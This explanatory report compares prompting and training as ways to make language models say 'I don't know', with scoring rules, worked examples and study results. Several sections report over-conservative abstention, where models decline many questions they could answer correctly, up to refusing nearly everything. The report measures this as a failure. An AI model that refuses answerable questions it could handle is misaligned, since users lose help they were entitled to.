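# Prompting versus training language models to say "I don't know"

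## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and how is abstention scored?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one word or word fragment at a time, and when it cannot supply the correct fact, it often produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong.

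A model abstains when it replies "I don't know", or something similar, instead of answering. There are two main ways to make a model abstain more often. One is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. The other is to train the model further so that it abstains without being instructed to.

### The input and the weights

A model's reply depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. Adding "if you don't know, say so" to the prompt may make "I don't know" a more probable reply, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the instruction is removed. Anyone who can type to a model can use this method. However, *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) points out that it relies on the model's existing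 ability to follow instructions, and that the results vary with the wording.

Abstention instructions come in two forms. A permission instruction only allows or asks the model to abstain when unsure. A stated scoring rule also gives the score for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, so the model can, in principle, work out how sure it needs to be to answer.

Training changes the model's weights, and the change remains in effect for every later question. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions paired with the replies the model should give, then adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more probable. To teach abstention this way, the developer makes "I don't know" the target reply for questions the model gets wrong.

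In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies to a batch of questions, rather than learning from replies someone has written, and a program scores each one. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with the updated model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty that the developer picks. A prompt could state the same scoring rule, which the model would then read without any change to its weights.

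The two approaches overlap somewhat, since Mohamadi and colleagues add an instruction permitting abstention to every question during training. Here, "abstention training" means any change to the weights meant to make the model decline to answer when it does not know, whatever the prompt contains. Developers make these changes late in development. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no research on building in abstention during pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

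The decision to abstain can also be made outside the model. The model answers every question, and an external threshold withholds any answer whose confidence score is too low. The score may be the model's verbal confidence, which is the probability of being correct that it gives in words or numbers, or P(True), which is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Either score can be a poor estimate of the chance of being right, so a researcher may have to rescale it first using questions with known answers.

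### Which refusals count

Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly as refusing to answer a query, and they give three reasons for it. The query may be flawed, the model may lack the knowledge to answer, or answering may conflict with human values, as when a request is dangerous. This report covers abstention due to lack of knowledge, so it doesn't count a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

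Whether a model should abstain can depend on the question alone or also on what the model knows. Some questions can't be answered by anyone, such as a request for a birthday that is nowhere on record, so every model should decline them. Other questions have answers that a particular model may not know. When asked in which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, for example, a model should answer if it can and decline if it can't. A list of unanswerable questions can therefore test any model, but testing whether a model declines what it does not know requires some way of finding out what it knows.

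Much of this literature uses the term "honesty". Yang and colleagues, drawing on a saying of Confucius, define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits ignorance on the rest. This is narrower than the everyday sense of honesty as the opposite of lying. They set lying aside because they assume that current models generally do not give wrong answers to questions they "know" unless somebody specifically induces them to.

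Nobody can read a model's knowledge directly, so they infer it from behaviour, counting an answer as known if the model answers the question correctly and as unknown if it doesn't. This is crude, as they acknowledge, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a falsehood learned from the training text counts as ignorance. They argue, though, that for general-knowledge questions a wrong answer is more likely to be an invention than a learned false belief. Most of the measures below rest on some version of this inference.

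Deciding whether a reply is an abstention takes some judgement. For example, a model may say it can't answer but then suggest a possible answer, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. A simple program that searches for stock phrases will misclassify some replies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two automatic graders with human labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, while a program that checked for matching phrases and listed answers agreed on 83.8%. Small differences in abstention rates between studies may therefore be due solely to how the replies were graded.

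### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model that has probability p of being correct on some question can expect, if it answers,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, that is,

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. With λ = 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining. With λ = 1, it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If p is 0.8, answering earns an average of 0.6 points at λ = 1 and 0.2 points at λ = 3. At λ = 9, answering loses an average of 1 point, so the model should abstain.

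Solving the same equation for λ gives λ = t/(1 − t), the penalty that enforces a chosen threshold t. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint, proposed stating this rule in the prompt, with a sample instruction to answer only above confidence t, since mistakes are penalized t/(1 − t) points.

Kalai and colleagues mostly use a different wording, in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. This is the same rule on a different scale, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the scores into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as it should when a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0.

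Moon traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a system should decline to decide. The newer idea is that a model might follow the rule when a prompt states it. According to Moon, for this to work, the model must be allowed to abstain, apply the threshold to its probability of being correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability. If the stated threshold rises while the estimates stay the same, a model that follows the rule cannot answer a larger share of questions, nor can it answer any question that it declined at the lower threshold. This can be checked from outside the model.

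### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With an instruction added to the prompt, it declines 20 of them, 15 that it had got wrong and 5 that it had got right. Its other answers don't change, so it now gets 55 right and 25 wrong.

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, here 80%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 25 out of 80, or 31%, down from 40%. Some papers report a hallucination rate, which is easy to confuse with risk but is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions, including those the model declined. The instruction lowers that rate from 40% to 25%.

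To see whether the model declined the right questions, one has to look at the 40 and the 60 separately. The prudence score, which Yang and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study, is the share of questions the original model could not answer that the changed model declines: 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the changed model now declines: 5 out of 60, or 8.3%. A good method makes the first high and keeps the second low. Their honesty score combines the two,

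honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness),

which comes to 64.6% in the example.

The measure of targeting, J, measures nearly the same thing as the honesty score. It is the abstention rate on questions the model would get wrong minus the rate on those it would get right, and it runs from −1 to 1. In the example, J is 0.375 − 0.083, or 0.29. If the two rates are the same as prudence and over-conservativeness, as they are here, the honesty score is (1 + J)/2.

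An honesty score of 50% indicates no ability to tell when to abstain. A model scores 50% if it never abstains or always abstains, and a model that abstains by coin toss scores 50% on average.

The two measures differ when the model's answers change. Yang and colleagues use the original model's answers as the reference. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses J in this setting, takes as its reference the model's answers under the prompt being tested, with a forced best guess wherever the model abstained.

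Suppose the instruction had also made the model get five questions wrong that it used to get right. The honesty score would stay at 64.6%, because those questions still count as known to the original model and the new model did not decline them. J would fall from 0.29 to 0.24, assuming the forced guesses match the original answers. If the instruction had instead corrected five wrong answers, prudence would rise from 37.5% to 42.9% without any more abstentions, because the formula drops questions that the model newly gets right. Yang and colleagues report accuracy alongside their scores partly for this reason. Training is more likely than an instruction to teach a model new answers, so the choice of reference can matter when comparing the two.

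Unlike these measures, the score depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. At λ = 1, the instruction raises the model's score from 60 − 40 = 20 points to 55 − 25 = 30. At λ = 3, the score rises from 60 − 120 = −60 to 55 − 75 = −20. Declining 15 questions the model would have answered wrongly adds 15λ points, and declining 5 it would have answered correctly subtracts 5, so the instruction changes the score by 15λ − 5 points.

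At λ = 3 that is a gain of 40 points, but the model would still do better to decline every question and score 0. A model beats this always-abstain baseline only if the accuracy of the answers it gives is above the threshold, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Here the model got 55 out of 80 right, or 69%. A model can fall below the baseline even when it chooses fairly well which questions to decline, as this one does, because it declines too few.

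For comparison, the last column of the table shows the same model declining 20 questions at random. On average, it would have answered 12 of them correctly and 8 incorrectly.

| | No instruction | With the instruction | 20 declined at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 25 / 20 | 48 / 32 / 20 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 25% | 32% |
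| J | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Honesty score | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −60 | −20 | −48 |

Declining questions at random lowers the hallucination rate from 40% to 32%. At λ = 3, it also raises the score by 12 points, because the model loses points on the average question and so loses fewer when it answers fewer questions. An improvement in either measure is therefore not evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

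### Why one number cannot rank two methods

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, so any single score over all the questions has to value it relative to those two outcomes. Overall accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, and the hallucination rate counts it the same as a correct one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate, which is the score at λ = 1, places it midway between the two.

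Accuracy is usually the main score reported, and it favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues cite two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Zhang and colleagues give a starker contrast. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right; another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). On a score with an error penalty λ, the second model does better until λ reaches about 8.4, a threshold of roughly 0.89, and the first does better beyond that. Someone who knows how heavily to penalize mistakes can use this score to choose between the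 two models as they stand. The score doesn't show which model abstains better, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

A model cannot raise J by declining at random, but J still depends on how much the model answers. If the model that can get 60 of 100 questions right answers only five of them, all correctly, it makes no errors, yet its J is 40/40 − 55/60, or 0.08. That is far below the 0.29 of the version that made 25 errors. Wen and colleagues list more than a dozen measures, conclude that no single one captures everything, and recommend reporting several.

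A better way to compare two methods is to hold coverage fixed. Zhang and colleagues borrow this approach from selective classification, an older line of work on classifiers that may decline to classify. Moving an external threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of risk against coverage, but a model under a given instruction, or one trained to abstain, typically gives only one point. To compare the two at matched coverage, the researcher moves the threshold until it lets through the same share of questions as the model answers by itself, then compares the risks.

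In the worked example, the coverage to match is 80%. Perfect selection would withhold 20 wrong answers and leave a risk of 25%, while random selection would leave it at 40%. The instruction's risk of 31% is a little more than halfway from random to perfect. If an external threshold on the same model's answers withheld 16 wrong ones and 4 right ones, its risk would be 24 out of 80, or 30%, making it a slightly better selector. We can conclude this because both methods start from the same 100 answers. When training has also changed the answers, a lower risk at matched coverage may come from better answers, better-chosen abstentions, or both.

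## Does permission to say "I don't know" change how often a model abstains?

Permission to say "I don't know" sometimes makes a model abstain much more often. In one experiment, adding a single sentence raised the average abstention rate of a dozen small models from 4% to 55%. In another, it took a model from answering nearly every question to answering almost none. The size of the change depends heavily on the model and the wording, and a higher abstention rate does not show that the model is declining the right questions.

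### What models do without permission

Models rarely abstain on factual questions when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining. Zong and colleagues gave three models plain questions from PopQA, which covers facts in the Wikidata database, many of them obscure. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 99.9%, and 44% of its answers were wrong. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 96%, and 68% of its answers were wrong.

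The prompt may have contributed to this, since it told the models to begin their reply with "Answer:", which doesn't encourage them to admit ignorance. But when Moon sent open models (models whose weights anyone can download) only the question, they still abstained just 4% of the time on average. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of short factual questions, the open model OLMo 2 7B got 6% right and abstained on 2%.

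### Adding one sentence

Zong and colleagues then gave the models permission to abstain by telling them, "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" The table shows the share of questions each model answered with and without this instruction on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified.

| Coverage | PopQA, no permission | PopQA, with permission | SimpleQA Verified, no permission | SimpleQA Verified, with permission |
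|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% | 100% | 16% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0% |

It is hard to tell which model produced the first row. In an appendix, Zong and colleagues give the access name of their GPT-5 mini as "openai/gpt-5.5", the name of a different model, and they don't explain the mismatch.

All three models answered fewer questions on the harder set, as expected if abstention depends at least partly on what a model knows. But how often a model abstained didn't reliably match how much it didn't know. Gemini got 73% of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrong without permission to abstain, yet declined only 38% with it. Llama declined every question, though it would have got about 5% right. GPT-5 mini's rates were much closer, at 87% wrong and 84% declined, but it declined almost as often when its best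 guess was right (76%) as when it was wrong (85%).

The wording of this prompt may have made models unusually likely to abstain. It asked any model that said "I don't know" to follow up with its best guess, so the model could abstain and still supply an answer. The prompt also gave a reply template with one line for the answer and another for the best guess, and Llama may have filled in both lines simply because they were there. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zong and colleagues' full prompt has the same two lines and Llama answered 45% of PopQA questions under it.

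The full prompt also states payoffs, asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and lists five principles, such as always telling the truth. Without the payoffs, it permits abstention but states no penalties, like the simple permission instruction. GPT-5 mini answered 76% of PopQA questions with this version and 29% with the simple instruction. The permission sentence is nearly the same in both, so most of this difference must come from the text around it.

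The request for a confidence score seems to be the main cause. When Zong and colleagues removed only that request from the full prompt, coverage fell from 56% to 25%. They think stating a confidence helps the model assess itself and keeps it from abstaining too broadly. A simpler possibility is that the score gives the model another way to express doubt. It can answer and report a confidence of 0.3, whereas under the simple instruction it can express doubt only by saying "I don't know".

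### Naming the reply or restricting it

Moon tested several wordings on the same questions, which makes it easier to tell what a particular line does. The main models are 12 checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights, from the open models OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, Moon used one checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, one saved after further training on preferred replies, and the developers' released version. None received extra abstention training for this part of the study.

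The full set has 1,000 questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The PopQA questions are spread evenly from obscure subjects to popular ones. Moon compared the wordings on 500 of the 1,000 questions, again half from each source. The models always gave their most probable reply, so random sampling did not cause the differences between prompts.

The line with the largest effect reads "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." It doesn't mention uncertainty or when to abstain. Adding it to a bare question raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 4% to 54%. Moon also added it to a stated scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75, which raised the average from 20% to 91%. No change to the threshold had nearly as large an effect.

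The next table gives abstention rates for the released version of each model and for eight other open models that Moon tested in a more exploratory way.

| Abstention rate | Question only | Question and "I abstain" line | Rule at t = 0.75 | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 58% | 70% | 97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% | 4% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% | 6% | 94% |
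| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 48% | 10% | 93% |
| *Mean of the 12 checkpoints* | *4%* | *54%* | *20%* | *91%* |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 90% | 36% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 52% | 6% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 42% | 17% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 53% | 54% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 30% | 32% | 49% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 18% | 16% | 40% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6% | 32% | 25% | 41% |

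The line raised abstention in every model, with or without the rule, but the size of the increase varied widely. Without the rule, Phi-4 went from 6% to 18% and OLMo 2 32B from 6% to 90%. Model size doesn't explain the variation, since the larger OLMo 2 abstained more than the smaller one while the larger Qwen3 abstained less. Training after pretraining doesn't explain it by itself either. OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 went through nearly the same steps, yet with the line OLMo 2 7B reached 81% and Tulu 3 only 23%. Since neither factor predicts the effect of such a line, it would have to be tested on each new model.

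The line does two things, and it isn't clear which of them raises the abstention rate. It names a reply that the model can use to abstain, and it rules out everything except that reply or a bare answer. Naming the reply might make it more probable, much as a suggestion would. Restricting the format could also raise the rate because it excludes hedged replies, such as a paragraph of background that ends in a tentative guess, so a model that would have hedged has to either answer or abstain.

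Moon also tested a permission line, "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", which gives the model a way to abstain without restricting the format. Used alone, it produced 55% abstention, almost exactly the same as the "I abstain" line alone. A brevity line, "Keep your reply to a few words", restricts the format but doesn't mention abstaining. Adding it to the scoring rule lowered abstention from 20% to 9%.

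This suggests that naming the reply accounts for most of the effect. The test isn't clean, however, because Moon tried the permission line only without the scoring rule and the brevity line only with it, so the 55% and the 9% have different baselines (4% and 20%). The permission line also words the reply differently from the "I abstain" line and adds a condition for using it. Separating the two effects would require comparing four versions of the same prompt, in which the added line names a reply, restricts the format, does both or does neither.

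A 2026 study by Ling and colleagues, which Moon cites, also suggests that offering a reply matters. Adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. The questions restricted the answer format with or without that option, so the difference was the option itself.

Models may have abstained less under the brevity line more because of how they abstain than because they were less willing to. With the scoring rule alone, about 13% of replies abstained openly, and about 8% counted as abstentions even though their first sentence didn't say so. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of the second kind, which Moon's language-model grader counted as abstentions but the phrase-matching program did not. A model told to keep to a few words has little room to talk around the question, and may give a name instead.

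Even small changes in the wording of a rule can affect how often models abstain. Moon reworded the 0.75 rule in three ways. Models abstained 35% of the time when the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if their chance of being correct was below 75% and listed the points for each outcome. They abstained 10% of the time when told to answer only if more than 75% sure and "otherwise, abstain", and 24% of the time when the prompt expressed the rule as a penalty for mistakes. All three versions imply the same threshold, so a model that applied it to a fixed estimate of its own accuracy would have abstained equally often each time.

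These overall rates also don't show how much a model's decision on the same question can vary between replies. Moon gave OLMo 3 the 0.75 rule on 100 questions and randomly sampled five replies to each. The overall abstention rate was 66%, close to the 69% when the model always gave its most probable reply. But it made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions.

At a 91% abstention rate, these models must be declining some questions they can answer. When Moon told the 12 checkpoints never to abstain, they got an average of 47% of the same 500 questions right. Even if they declined the 53% they got wrong, they would have to decline another 38% of the questions to reach 91%, all of which they had answered correctly.

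### Questions with no answer

The questions discussed so far all have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that have no definite answer or that can't be answered from the information supplied. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner hasn't given the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some based on false premises and some about events after the model's training.

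Their main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. They count more replies as abstentions than Moon does, since a reply that points out the missing weight or adds a caveat can qualify. A small language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Without special instructions, recall varied from almost zero on a set of medical questions to nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows. Model size had almost no effect on average recall. Kirichenko and colleagues then found that a carefully written system prompt, which is text a developer places before the user's question, increased abstention. So the effect of instructions isn't limited to questions that test a model's memory.

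They doubt that the system prompt fixes what they see as the underlying problem, an inability to reason about uncertainty. An increase in recall can't show whether it does, since abstaining more on every question would also raise recall. But one of their own observations suggests that the problem isn't always inability. Models trained to reason step by step often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Such a model has apparently detected that something is missing but doesn't abstain because of it. An instruction might well help with that, although it couldn't help a model that never detected the gap.

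### Adding examples to the prompt

A prompt can include worked examples instead of a description of when to abstain. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on questions about what was true at a particular time. Each question came with a document, and the model was supposed to reply "No Answer" if there was no correct answer. For instance, one question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, but she had divorced in 1965.

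Zhou and colleagues compared a plain prompt with three that contained positive, negative or contrastive examples. Negative examples increased abstention the most. With them, the model correctly replied "No Answer" to more of the unanswerable questions, but it also gave that reply to more of the answerable ones, which Zhou and colleagues call "over-prudent". Positive examples had almost the same effect as contrastive ones, and on the easier of two question sets, even positive examples made the model abstain more. The examples seem to have worked partly as a general hint to say "No Answer", regardless of their type.

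A hint like that can be harmful when most questions have answers. In the original version of the easier set, only 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. If a prompt raised abstention by 10 percentage points on both answerable and unanswerable questions in a set with that mix, about seven in eight of the added abstentions would be on questions the document answers.

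## Does a model abstain more when the prompt makes errors costlier?

Unlike an instruction that only permits a model to say "I don't know", a stated scoring rule specifies how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues make the main case for using one. They argue that models guess because the usual way of grading them rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, which is the scoring rule with λ = 0. Under this rule, a model should always guess, however unsure it is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above 0.

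*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares model evaluations to a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student does best by answering every question. Outside school, students learn the value of admitting uncertainty, but developers judge models mainly by exams of this kind.

Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential evaluations, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there the credit is small. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

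Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Some training also uses right-or-wrong grading directly. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess is never worse than an abstention during training.

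The incentive doesn't make abstention impossible. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the plain questions from SimpleQA, it declined 63% of them. (The model that Zong and colleagues call GPT-5 mini declined almost none of a similar set, but their prompt told it to begin with "Answer:".)

They propose a stated scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, as a remedy. A model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and a developer can run an existing benchmark at several confidence thresholds. They intend this for evaluations and acknowledge that ordinary users rarely specify a threshold.

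### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared plain questions with prompts that stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In these prompts, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, so it didn't have to derive the threshold from a list of points.

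In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, stating the rule also improved every model's score.

| | Share correct, no rule | Score at λ = 1, no rule | Score at λ = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four became more cautious, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still answered too often given the penalty for errors, and scored below the always-abstain baseline.

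Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall is the most striking because it needed only a small improvement to reach zero. Its share correct minus its score gives an error rate of about 28% on the plain questions. If it had declined about one in six of the questions it got wrong and kept all its correct answers, it would have scored zero at a penalty of 3. It still scored below zero when the prompt included the threshold for that penalty.

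Even with the rule in the prompt, the models gave wrong answers that they could have caught. Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed, replacing the answer with "I don't know" if they didn't. This check raised every model's score at every stated penalty above zero; at λ = 1, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With no rule in the prompt, the same check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

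The largest response to a stated rule was a decrease in abstention. With a threshold of 0, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. But the prompt for a threshold of 0 instructs the model never to abstain, so this result shows that a prompt can stop GPT-5-mini from abstaining but doesn't show that the model was weighing payoffs.

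### Penalties as high as 100

Mohamadi and colleagues stated much larger penalties, but these barely changed how often models abstained. They gave 11 frontier models questions from GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), MedQA (medical licensing questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the prompt, they allowed the model to abstain, set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximize its expected score.

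The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, neither rate changed much when the penalty for errors rose from 1 to 100. Models trained to reason at length, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the rest, and in some cases accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

How bad this is depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows how sure a model must be for answering to score better on average than abstaining, and the average score of a model that answers every question and gets 90% right.

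| Penalty λ | Certainty needed to answer | Average score when answering everything, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 96% | −1.6 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 |

A model this accurate should rarely abstain when the error penalty λ is 1, so an abstention rate near zero is reasonable there. Even at λ = 5, it should answer most questions. But the models abstain too little at λ = 25 and λ = 100, where they would have scored far higher by declining every question.

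The size of the stated penalty had almost no effect on the models and tasks that Mohamadi and colleagues tested. They conclude that prompts "cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer". That conclusion covers prompts in general, but other prompts have large effects, such as the "I abstain" line on Moon's small models and the zero-threshold prompt on GPT-5-mini.

They also argue that the failure is too widespread across models, sizes and penalties to be caused by the prompt format. But a researcher can rule out the format only by changing it, not by testing more models or penalties. Still, the prompts that raised abstention so much did so on factual recall, mostly in small models, so they don't show whether any wording would make these 11 models decline maths problems they are likely to get wrong.

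### The same rule in small open models

Moon prompted the 12 small checkpoints described earlier using the exact threshold wording of Kalai and colleagues, with and without the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table compares abstention at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Abstention rate | Rule, t = 0.5 | Rule, t = 0.9 | Rule and "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | Rule and "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
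|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| *Mean of the 12 checkpoints* | *24%* | *19%* | *93%* | *92%* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Raising the threshold should increase abstention or leave it unchanged. Instead, average abstention across the 12 checkpoints fell by 5.5 percentage points without the "I abstain" line and by 0.8 points with it.

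The second result could be a ceiling effect, since a rate of 93% has little room to rise. But the average didn't rise without the line either, when it had plenty of room. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. If a model follows the rule and its estimates stay fixed, it never answers a question at one threshold that it declined at a lower one. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and found them on an average of 13.5% of questions. The rate ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints.

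Some of these reversals may not be failures to follow the rule. Reading a higher threshold might change a model's estimate, and some decisions may be so close that any change of wording would reverse them. The count also depends on how abstentions are graded. When Moon counted only abstentions stated in the first sentence, the OLMo 3 checkpoints reversed on 32% to 54% of questions and the others on at most 2.3%. The evidence of erratic decisions under the plain rule is therefore strongest for OLMo 3.

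With the "I abstain" line, reversals were much rarer, at 0.2% to 7.6% of questions, so models with flat rates in that condition could still have been following the rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, which is what the rule requires if the model estimated its chance of being right at below 50% on nearly all of them. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right. It may therefore have followed the rule but underestimated its chance of being right on many questions.

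### Ignoring the rule or misjudging the answer

The results of Mohamadi and colleagues have the same ambiguity in reverse, because abstention rates alone can't show whether a model that keeps answering is overconfident or fails to apply the penalty. A model that assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer should keep answering even at a penalty of 100. If it is actually right 90% of the time, it will lose heavily because of its overconfidence, not because it misapplies the penalty. However, the researchers also saw models express uncertainty in their reasoning and answer anyway, which overconfidence doesn't explain.

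One way to separate them is to choose payoffs that make confidence irrelevant. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024, two versions each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. In one condition, correct answers and refusals both scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a point, so answering could never score higher than refusing, however sure the model was. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions.

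They then kept the payoffs and removed the question, leaving a gamble on four boxes. The same models refused to bet 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could work out that the bet was bad, but usually didn't act on this when they also had a science question to answer.

Wu and colleagues think the difficulty is in combining three tasks: answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and comparing the payoffs. They tried listing these as steps in one prompt, and also giving each step its own prompt and passing the results to the next. The table shows the average scores when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which makes the threshold for answering 89%. Always refusing would score 0.

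| Average of six models | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

MMLU is a broad set of academic multiple-choice questions. Stating the payoffs helped only slightly. Separating the steps helped much more, but the average was still negative on two of the three sets.

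The three separate prompts lowered the average GPQA score from 0.35 to 0.30 when the penalty for errors was small, with 4 points for a correct answer and 1 lost for a wrong one. A model should never refuse under this scoring, because even a random choice among four options gains a quarter of a point on average. Wu and colleagues say reasoning models need the separate prompts too.

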